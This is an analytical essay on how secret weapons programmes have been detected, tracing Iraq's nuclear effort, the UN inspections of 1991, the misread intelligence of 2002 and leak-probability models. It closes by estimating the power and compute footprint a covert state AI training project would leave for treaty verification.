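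Iraq may have considered using safeguarded material as early as 1987. An Iraqi study that September calculated how much faster Tarmiya could work if it started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 per cent. Iraq held a very similar stock, 1.77 tonnes at 2.6 per cent, which it had bought from Italy and placed under safeguards. The study's author denied knowing where the uranium would come from.

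By December 1990 engineers had installed a chemical plant at Tuwaitha and hoped to recover 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in two to three months. Iraq timed the work around the inspections, which normally took place every six months. Inspectors had checked the fuel in November, and Iraq intended to turn the uranium into metal by April 1991. It could then have announced a bomb at about the time the inspectors found the fuel missing. Coalition bombing during the Gulf War badly damaged the building and stopped the work.

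### How close Iraq was to a bomb

According to a US National Intelligence Estimate from this period, quoted by the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq could build a nuclear device in "six months to a year" if it had highly enriched uranium. The device would have been too big for a missile. The estimate described the crash programme fairly well but left open whether Iraq could make its own material. John Deutch, later director of the CIA, wrote in 1992 that underestimating the size of Iraq's effort had been a more serious mistake than misjudging its timetable.

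| Source of bomb material | Progress by January 1991 | Likely earliest result, per Albright |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded reactor fuel | Extraction plant installed | One device between summer and the end of 1991 |
| Calutrons | 8 of 90 separators at Tarmiya | First 15 kilograms in 1992 with low-enriched feed or mid-1993 without, and probably at least a year or two later |
| Centrifuges | Several reliable designs, but no working plant | Plant planned for 1994 |

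The most alarming assessments came soon after the war, when UN inspectors thought the calutrons were 18 to 30 months from producing enough uranium for one to three bombs. Some of the early estimates assumed that Iraq had largely solved its technical problems. Jafar encouraged this belief, and inspectors also misunderstood an Iraqi statistic. The Iraqis reported that the larger machines at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35 per cent, meaning the share of each run that a machine spent collecting any uranium at all. The inspectors took it to mean the share of time that the machines worked at full output.

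Albright found from monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized that these machines produced only 15 per cent of what they could have made in 1990 running continuously at full output. In Tarmiya's best month, its eight separators reached about 5 per cent of their planned production. All the calutrons together had made about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, containing some 73 grams of uranium-235. This was about 0.5 per cent of the uranium-235 Iraq needed for its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade material.

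Assessments of the bomb also differ. The Wisconsin Project says inspectors determined that Iraq had a successful design and lacked only the material to fuel it. Reiter argues that Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out the explosive lenses, the neutron source or the shaping of the uranium. The Washington Institute reported estimates ranging from a few months to three or four years and noted that inspectors lacked documents on this question. Reiter's view seems closer to the evidence for January 1991, since even the crash programme was several months behind and would have produced one heavy device at best. But Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, thinks that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it could very possibly have made nuclear weapons by the mid-to-late 1990s. Albright's dates for the calutrons and centrifuges are consistent with that.

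The coalition bombed Iraq without knowing how large the country's nuclear programme was. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, the air campaign missed significant parts of it. The US Air Force chief of staff, Merrill McPeak, conceded that Iraq still had enough capability to produce weapons by 2000. Before the war, the IAEA's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear work had come from a single site, Tuwaitha. In January 1992 the agency published a map of 20 sites, but it still left out Rashdiya, where Obeidi's group had developed the centrifuges.

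## How inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme and how the lesson misled in 2002

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors a chance to look for what they had missed in the 1980s. On 3 April 1991 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the means of making them. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections. A new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the other inspections and assisted the IAEA.

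### What was new in 1991

The resolution did not spell out the inspectors' powers. UN officials set these out in a letter, which Iraq first rejected and then accepted on 14 May under an implied threat of renewed military action. As Tucker (1996) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, inspectors could now enter any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could also question staff, take samples, demand documents and photograph sites from the air.

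The IAEA's own inspectors mainly knew civilian nuclear fuel, so the five recognised nuclear powers nominated specialists in enrichment and bomb design to join the teams. Governments also supplied intelligence. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the early teams, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that governments would not have offered it before the war, and that the IAEA's directors would probably have refused it. They add that inspectors worked without armed escorts in a country whose security forces could stop them at any time, so their access depended on constant negotiation, Security Council support and some risk-taking.

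### How the calutrons came to light

The first team arrived in mid-May under Dimitri Perricos. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, he recalls that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high had hidden the part of Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors never entered. His team found huge magnets there that the Iraqis said were for physics experiments.

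The team also went to Tarmiya. During the war, American analysts had thought the site might make centrifuges or missiles. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of people then rushed to carry equipment out. The Americans concluded that the site was important and later destroyed it. The inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles but were less sure what the plant was for. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the buildings on either side held 132 one-megawatt transformers.

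A veteran of the Manhattan Project recognised the layout. He sorted the team's photographs into two piles, one showing a large hall and the other a smaller one. He said Iraq would have enriched uranium to 5 per cent in the large hall and to a higher level in the smaller one, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge.

At about the same time, a man fled Iraq and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. According to Tucker, information from a human source helped to explain large saucer-shaped objects that American analysts had been unable to identify in satellite pictures. Many specialists found it hard to believe that any country would choose calutrons, but once the inspectors had both the defector's account and the pictures of these heavy objects, they knew what to look for.

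In May and June, observers saw the Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving the objects, more than 20 of them on trucks. On 23 June, guards kept the inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, though the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When the guards let them in three days later, the site was empty.

On 28 June the team went without warning to a military compound near Fallujah, which specialists had picked out on satellite photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove 30 kilometres around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at them, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq put together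 a different convoy without the magnets.

The photographs proved that Iraq was hiding something large, but not that it had enriched uranium. Iraq said the first calutrons the inspectors saw were scientific mass spectrometers. A calutron is in effect a giant mass spectrometer, so pictures alone could not disprove Iraq's claim.

Laboratory analysis helped uncover Iraq's programme. During the first eight inspections, teams collected 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, water and building materials, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995). Some contained uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared and had very little uranium-235. Commercial enrichment plants discard uranium with about 0.3 per cent uranium-235, but material on one recovered calutron part had only 0.06 per cent. Only calutrons or lasers could have removed so much,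 and nobody thought Iraq was ahead of the West in laser enrichment.

Samples could also mislead inspectors. One American scientist apparently carried particles from his own laboratory to several Iraqi sites. Even uncontaminated samples could show only what kind of work had gone on, not the programme's size or what Iraq wanted the uranium for.

According to an often-repeated story, American laboratories had already found uranium particles on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage before the war. Davis and Kay do not mention this, so it is uncertain how much it helped the discovery. If the story is true, the particles could have shown that someone was enriching uranium near the hostages, but not which buildings to search.

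Iraq declared its enrichment programmes under heavy UN pressure after the truck chase. Its scientists gave the inspectors seminars on the calutrons and helped them recover parts from the desert, but the scientists still denied any intention of building a bomb.

### The documents of September 1991

The inspectors needed written evidence to disprove Iraq's denial. Iraqi staff had been moving their records around since the inspections began, and almost every site had no documents.

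In September, Kay led a team of 45 to Baghdad to find the records. On 23 September, at a design centre, they found calculations for an implosion bomb and reports on experiments with its explosives, neutron source and firing system. The next day they found personnel and purchasing records in buildings across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months.

Some inspectors left the building with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes. Iraqi forces then held the team in the car park for four days while the government staged demonstrations nearby. The inspectors photographed some documents and read others to their headquarters over the telephone. In the end both sides agreed that each could copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

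The documents linked the bomb work to Al Atheer, a site for explosives and materials research that inspectors had already visited. Iraqi officials then acknowledged the weapons programme. Between April and June 1992, Iraqi soldiers destroyed Al Atheer's main buildings under UN supervision.

The inspectors suspected that Iraq was hiding more. In July 1991 one team warned that the full extent of the centrifuge work had probably "yet to be revealed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Davis and Kay noticed that Iraq had imported materials much more sophisticated than those needed for the centrifuges it handed over.

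### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected. He had run the ministry in charge of the weapons programmes. According to Albright, Iraq immediately gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. The IAEA also learned of the crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Inspectors had accounted for all of that fuel, so measurements alone could not have revealed the plan.

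Kamel himself had ordered the concealment in 1991 and had told a senior scientist to keep a set of the nuclear documents, according to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's report on weapons intelligence. Saddam's officials presumably handed the material over because they expected Kamel to reveal it anyway.

UNSCOM had been making slower progress on biological weapons. Iraq said that only ten scientists had worked on them, all on defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that there seemed to be no middle managers among them, and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. At the Al Hakam factory, which supposedly made pesticide and animal feed, inspectors found a dryer that produced particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size for people to inhale. After Kamel's defection, Iraq admitted that it had produced about 30,000 litres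 of biological agents before the war, while American intelligence agencies had estimated up to 1,000. UNSCOM blew up the Al Hakam factory in June 1996.

Tucker describes Iraq's tactics as "cheat and retreat". Officials tried to work out what the inspectors knew and admitted only that much, each time saying the new declaration was complete. This habit later made it hard for Iraq to convince anyone when it really had nothing left to declare.

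### How safeguards changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to help it find undeclared nuclear work in member states that, unlike Iraq, had not signed away their rights after a war. Environmental sampling, which includes wiping dust from surfaces, became a regular inspection method in 1996. Laboratories can measure single particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) explains that they can also date plutonium particles. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. Inspectors can use this to check whether a plant that is supposed to be shut has been operating.

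Samples had already helped the IAEA find that the plutonium North Korea declared did not match the reprocessing it had done. North Korea then refused further steps that the IAEA considered necessary, and the agency could not resolve the discrepancy with samples alone.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can choose to add to its existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The protocol still gives inspectors much less freedom than Iraq had to allow in 1991.

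Inspectors also need to know where to look. Before 1991 the IAEA had the authority to request a special inspection of a suspect site, but it had never done so, and no member state had asked it to request one in Iraq. Air sampling often cannot locate a secret plant, because the plant may release gas only in short puffs and shifting winds make the source hard to trace. A network of air samplers dense enough to catch such releases would be very expensive, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

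Rivers are easier to monitor because pollution travels only downstream. In Iraq, the IAEA tested water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations every two years. This gave it a good chance of detecting any significant plutonium production, but a small centrifuge plant would be harder to detect because it releases far less.

Even the special monitoring in Iraq had limits. Albright notes that its designers did not expect it to find theoretical studies, small laboratory experiments or single centrifuges. They aimed to detect Iraq acquiring bomb material or other essential parts before it could finish a weapon.

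### The estimate of October 2002

In October 1997, the IAEA reported "no indications that there remains in Iraq any physical capability" to make useful amounts of bomb material, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace records. Inspections ended in late 1998 after Iraq stopped cooperating.

In *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright and Hamza (1998) pointed out that finding no evidence of activity was different from having evidence that there was none. They thought Iraqi scientists were probably still improving the design of a bomb, and that Iraq could build one within two to twelve months if it obtained the nuclear material. The distinction was sound, but it turned out that the scientists were not still working on the design.

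American intelligence agencies were more cautious at first. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps to revive the programme.

Their view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It also judged that Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. Agencies disagreed, and the IAEA joined the debate after inspections resumed that November.

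| Organisation | Likely purpose of the tubes | Had Iraq revived its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| US Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes, judging from other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | At most to a limited extent |
| IAEA | Rockets | No sign of it |

The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, including every site where satellite images had shown suspicious activity. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no indication of resumed nuclear work. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991.

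### Why the CIA misread the tubes

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's specialists on conventional weapons called rockets a highly unlikely use for the tubes, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which the Department of Energy had circulated a year earlier. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

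The tubes would also have made very poor centrifuges. Iraq's best centrifuge before the war had achieved 1.9 separative work units a year. According to the commission, that was four to five times what a centrifuge made from one of these tubes would have achieved, which puts the tube centrifuge at only about 0.4 units. An implosion bomb requires roughly 5,000 units, so Iraq would have needed about 12,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, which agrees with the commission's figure of 10,000 to 14,000. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 or more centrifuges, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. Iraq also already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts that would have suited centrifuges better.

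Some of the evidence was puzzling, because Iraq had asked for much more precise tubes than its rockets had used before. The Iraq Survey Group heard that engineers wanted to make the rockets more accurate and were under pressure to show their superiors quick results.

The commission traces the misjudgement largely to the shock of 1991. In November 1990 the agencies had seen no coordinated Iraqi weapons programme and expected no bomb before the late 1990s. After the war they learned how much Iraq had hidden. During 2002, according to the National Intelligence Council, analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

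Analysts reasonably suspected that Iraq still wanted a bomb, but they came to treat this suspicion as a fact and demanded evidence that Iraq did not have a programme. Almost nothing Iraq did could then have counted against the theory. The CIA dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and suggested that the agencies had found little other evidence because Iraq was hiding the programme well.

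The analysts also drew too broad a lesson from 1991. Iraq had deceived inspectors who visited only a few declared buildings. By 1998, inspectors had spent seven years conducting much more intrusive inspections and had destroyed its known nuclear plants. Iraq's earlier deception was therefore weak evidence that it could hide another large programme.

The CIA also went months without properly examining documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The US embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, and the State Department soon raised doubts about them. The IAEA saw almost at once that they were forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

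### Whether politics shaped the estimate

The commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and every analyst it asked denied that pressure had affected them. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* objects that the commission never examined how policymakers used intelligence. It argues that American thinking about Iraq had been "hyper-politicised" since 1991. On its account, the US government needed new adversaries to justify its military budget after the Soviet threat faded, and Iraq became the leading "rogue state". From the mid-1990s Washington also wanted to remove Saddam. The paper says that in this atmosphere nobody seriously considered that the inspections might have worked.

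The earlier estimates count against the strongest version of this argument. American policy was hostile to Iraq throughout the 1990s, yet as late as December 2000 the agencies reported that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its programme. They changed their assessment after learning of the tubes, and the October 2002 estimate included the dissenting views.

But the commission's report contains evidence that politics mattered. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence of a revived programme, though they were the main evidence for one, but still agreed that Iraq had revived it. The department relied partly on the Niger reports, which no other agency considered significant. One of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The analyst also insisted that there had been no political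 pressure.

The memory of 1991 best explains how the CIA interpreted the tubes, since it accounts for analysts dismissing contrary evidence. Politics better explains why the Department of Energy endorsed a conclusion after rejecting the main evidence for it. Officials can adjust their views to suit a coming war without being told to, so the commission could easily have missed this kind of influence when it asked about pressure.

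## How often secret programmes are found and how late

The table below compares detection lags in the four cases, counted from the start dates shown.

| Programme and outside party | Start | First suspicion | Purpose known | Lag | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Soviet Union | August 1942 | Late 1941 | Early 1942 | None | Informants |
| Manhattan Project, Germany | August 1942 | About 1940, if Otto Hahn remembered correctly | August 1945 | 3 years | The bombing of Hiroshima |
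| Biopreparat, Britain and the United States | April 1974 | By September 1975 | Late 1989 | About 15½ years | A defector |
| Dimona, United States | October 1957 | 1958 or summer 1960 | December 1960 | Just over 3 years | A visiting professor and photographs |
| Iraqi enrichment, IAEA and the United States | Late 1981 | During the 1980s, for centrifuges only | Mid-1991 | Nearly 10 years | A defector, inspections and documents |

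Some of these dates are debatable. If the Manhattan Project began with Roosevelt's uranium committee in 1939, the Soviet Union took more than two years to detect it.

The length of the delay before detection was not always the most important factor. The United States understood what Dimona was more than six years before Israel assembled its first nuclear devices, but did not stop the project. Biopreparat already had its factories by the time Pasechnik defected.

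### Other nuclear programmes

American officials were suspicious of South Africa's nuclear work by the mid-1970s. In 1977 the Soviet Union told them that one of its satellites had found an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert, according to the National Academies. The public did not learn that South Africa had built six bombs until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had already dismantled them. IAEA inspectors then used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its daily output. Even with South Africa's full cooperation, they could confirm the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium only to within 25 kilograms, about enough for one implosion bomb.

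Evidence of a secret Iranian centrifuge programme began to emerge in 1995, but an Iranian opposition group did not reveal the plant at Natanz until August 2002. Iran told the IAEA about a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in September 2009, days before American, British and French leaders exposed it. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

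North Korea's reactors are easy to watch from space, but its enrichment work is much harder to follow, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). In late 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected "a few small cascades", the Deccan Herald reported.

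In 2018 researchers suggested that a large hall at Kangson was another North Korean enrichment plant. In eight winter images, its roof was free of snow while neighbouring roofs were covered, so something inside was probably giving off heat. But The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) quotes the team's leader, Jeffrey Lewis, as saying the team could not tell whether the hall was an enrichment plant. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) disputed the identification.

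Analysts can follow construction more easily at a site they already watch. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) tracked a suspected new enrichment hall from a bare frame in March 2025 to a finished exterior in June.

The National Academies reviewed US detection of sixteen foreign nuclear programmes and in 2005 called the record good. They wrote that in every known case American intelligence learned of the effort relatively early and well before the country had a bomb. It often got the details wrong. For example, analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test but thought it would not operate for another three years.

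This verdict is fair if detection means learning that a programme exists, but it overstates how well purpose and scale were understood. The National Academies say that Israel's refusal to allow meaningful inspections removed any doubt about Dimona's purpose, yet American visitors were still reporting in 1967 that the site had no reprocessing plant. The Academies also say that the United States identified and destroyed key Iraqi facilities in 1991, but American aircraft bombed the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was.

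### How accurate the estimates were

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, spent several years in government archives comparing how American, British, West German and East German intelligence agencies judged foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the American overestimate of Iraq in 2002 was unusual.

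An agency can have a high success rate and still miss every secret programme. If eight out of 100 countries have secret programmes and the agency reports that none does, it is right about 92 per cent of them. It is unclear how far this explains Bollfrass's figure, but the ratio of underestimates to overestimates is a better guide to the risk of missing something.

Bollfrass also found that agencies judged larger and more complex programmes less accurately, even though they could collect more information about them. Size may make a programme easier to notice but harder to understand. Agencies were especially likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy, presumably because civilian plants gave weapons work a plausible cover.

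He also found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates, even when inspectors checked only declared sites, and that estimates were less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although foreign purchases might be expected to leave a trail. British and American agencies were watching the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan when he began importing nuclear equipment, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

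Other researchers have judged the American record less favourably. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which the article attributes to learning from early failures. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes an uneven American record that included both overestimates and underestimates.

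These results do not necessarily conflict, because judging whether a government wants a bomb is a different task from judging what its engineers can build. The government itself may not have decided whether it wants one.

### The record of international inspections

Baker reviewed how well inspectors and other monitoring systems had enforced nuclear treaties. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities at undeclared sites while subject to those safeguards, without the IAEA noticing. The IAEA also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

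The agency has a systematic method only for declared sites, where it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. It depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

Baker found no known major failure in countries that had also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But this stronger system is nearly untested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol. Even there, Baker knew of no secret enrichment or reprocessing plant from that period. Inspectors did find unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites, but one partial success is weak evidence that the system would catch a determined state.

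The IAEA is also slow to rule out secret work. For 2021, it was still checking 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Baker counts seven states that sought nuclear weapons while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None obtained them while a member, though North Korea did after leaving. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, since a war stopped Iraq's programme and an air strike destroyed Syria's suspected reactor.

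Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than the plants that precede them. The International Monitoring System, a network designed to have 300 sensor stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but by then the country already had a working device.

### Small centrifuge plants

The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues that secret enrichment is becoming easier to carry out and harder to detect. He examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. If so, controls on technology cannot stop a determined government, and other countries need to pay more attention to why it wants a bomb.

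Even a plant able to supply ten bombs a year would use only about 300 kilowatts of electricity, according to the National Academies, so remote sensors would have little to detect. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a scientific review, reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret programmes from environmental traces. According to the review, more research could help, but simple countermeasures could defeat such a system, so long-term verification will probably rely on other methods.

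The known cases support Kemp's doubts about remote sensors. An opposition group revealed Natanz, and North Korea showed its plant to Hecker. Intelligence about Khan's smuggling network exposed Libya's programme, which relied on purchased equipment. A country that made its own centrifuges would leave fewer purchases to trace.

However, Kemp's argument does not show that the hundreds of people in a secret weapons programme would all keep quiet.

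### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings.

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any one year. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of exposures per year. If exposures happen at random and independently, the chance of at least one within t years is:

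L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated p from three exposed secrets. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time it came out, and solved the equation for the lowest possible p.

| Exposed secret | People | Years | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
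| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest value, 4.09 in a million, to give the secret-keepers the best possible odds. For a programme of 50,000 people, roughly the size of the Soviet biological one, the expression in square brackets is 0.185, and the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of exposure over 16 years. For 125,000 people over three years, roughly the Manhattan Project's size and duration, the expression is 0.400 and the chance is 70 per cent.

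Readers soon noticed that the original formula was wrong if the number of people changed over time. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the changing risk over the whole period. The correction does not affect the two results above, because both assume a constant number of people. This assumption is crude for the Manhattan Project, since several hundred thousand workers passed through it.

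The answer also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, divided p by 52 and counted in weeks, which raises the Manhattan Project's figure from 70 to 78 per cent. The yearly version allows at most one expected exposure a year, so over three years it never gives more than 95 per cent, no matter how many people know the secret or how badly they keep it.

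### What the formula leaves out

In the most detailed critique of the model, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions, most of whom probably knew nothing. The same problem arises with secret weapons programmes. At the Soviet virus institute Vector, only about 30 of 4,200 employees officially knew that the work was for attack. At that share, about 360 of the 50,000 people in the example would have known, and the chance of exposure over 16 years would fall from 95 to 2 per cent.

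But counting only insiders is inconsistent with using a value of p based on whole institutions. With Grimes's highest value, 245 in a million, the same 360 people have a 74 per cent chance of exposing the secret. We cannot tell from the available data whether 2 or 74 per cent is closer to the truth.

Grimes also assumes in his model that any leak exposes the secret. Manhattan Project security officers recorded more than 1,500 leaks in about 220,000 person-years of work, or about one per 150 person-years. Grimes's lowest p implies one exposure per 244,000 person-years. Leaks were therefore more than 1,600 times as common as that, yet as far as anyone knows, none convinced Germany that the United States was about to have a bomb.

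Hagen makes a similar point about the Tuskegee study, whose researchers published their work in medical journals long before there was a public scandal. He also notes that confessions and rumours often fail to persuade anyone because many are false.

Leaks are also not independent of one another. Pasechnik's defection helped lead to Alibek's, and Harry Gold's confession exposed David Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg. If leaks cluster like this, the quiet periods between clusters will be longer than the formula predicts for the same average number of leaks. Harsh punishment of one leaker could also deter others.

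Finally, a secret may only need to last a limited time. The Manhattan Project needed to hide its purpose from Germany and Japan for three years, and it did. Grimes is probably right that secrets last mainly because few people know them, but his formula cannot give a reliable probability for any particular programme.

### Secrets that nobody has found

Grimes could estimate p only from secrets that had already come out. He acknowledged that this might make p too high, but thought his other cautious assumptions more than offset it. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the bad ones, because those are the ones you notice.

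This selection bias also makes the average detection lag look too short. If ten states began secret programmes in 1990 and five of these came to light after an average of eight years, a historian writing in 2026 would report an average lag of eight years. But the other five programmes would have stayed secret for 36 years, so the average for all ten would be at least 22.

Accuracy statistics have the same weakness, because researchers can score an estimate only against what they now know. If an agency said that a country had no secret programme and the country is still hiding one, the estimate counts as correct.

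Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. States usually want bombs for deterrence or prestige, which requires telling others about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. But of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce them. Programmes that a government abandoned before building a bomb would be easier to keep secret, since there would be nothing to announce.

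Both reasons are weaker for biological weapons. A state gains little prestige by announcing a weapon that most countries have promised never to possess. A change of leadership helped to expose the Soviet programme, but only in part.

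## What a secret AI project would leave to be seen

No secret state AI project has come to light, so researchers use the data centres that companies build openly to estimate what one would look like. Developers train an advanced AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Researchers usually count these chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

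A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, though published estimates vary. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 in total, because the servers around the chips and the network switches also need power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which gives 100 megawatts. At 130 megawatts, the cluster would need a little over half the capacity of K-25's wartime power station, and more than 2,000 times the power a centrifuge plant needs to enrich uranium for one bomb a year.

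The biggest known AI sites are much larger. The research institute Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other public documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In late 2025 the institute put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 691 megawatts. At xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, about 110,000 newer and faster Nvidia chips were already running. A government that wanted to lead the world in AI would need at least this much computing capacity. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that an American national project could bring forward the growth of AI computing power by two years.

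A state that only wanted to break a treaty could manage with far fewer chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, then:

operations = chips × 0.4 × 10^15 × seconds

Koopmanschap and Barten compare several treaty proposals, which would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the highest limit. A cluster of just 1,000, drawing 1.3 megawatts, would reach the lowest in 29 days.

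### Cooling, buildings and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a modern AI site usually has its cooling equipment on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate the site's power. According to 404 Media, the real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice their model's estimate, so they might estimate a site with 130 megawatts of cooling at anywhere from 65 to 260 megawatts.

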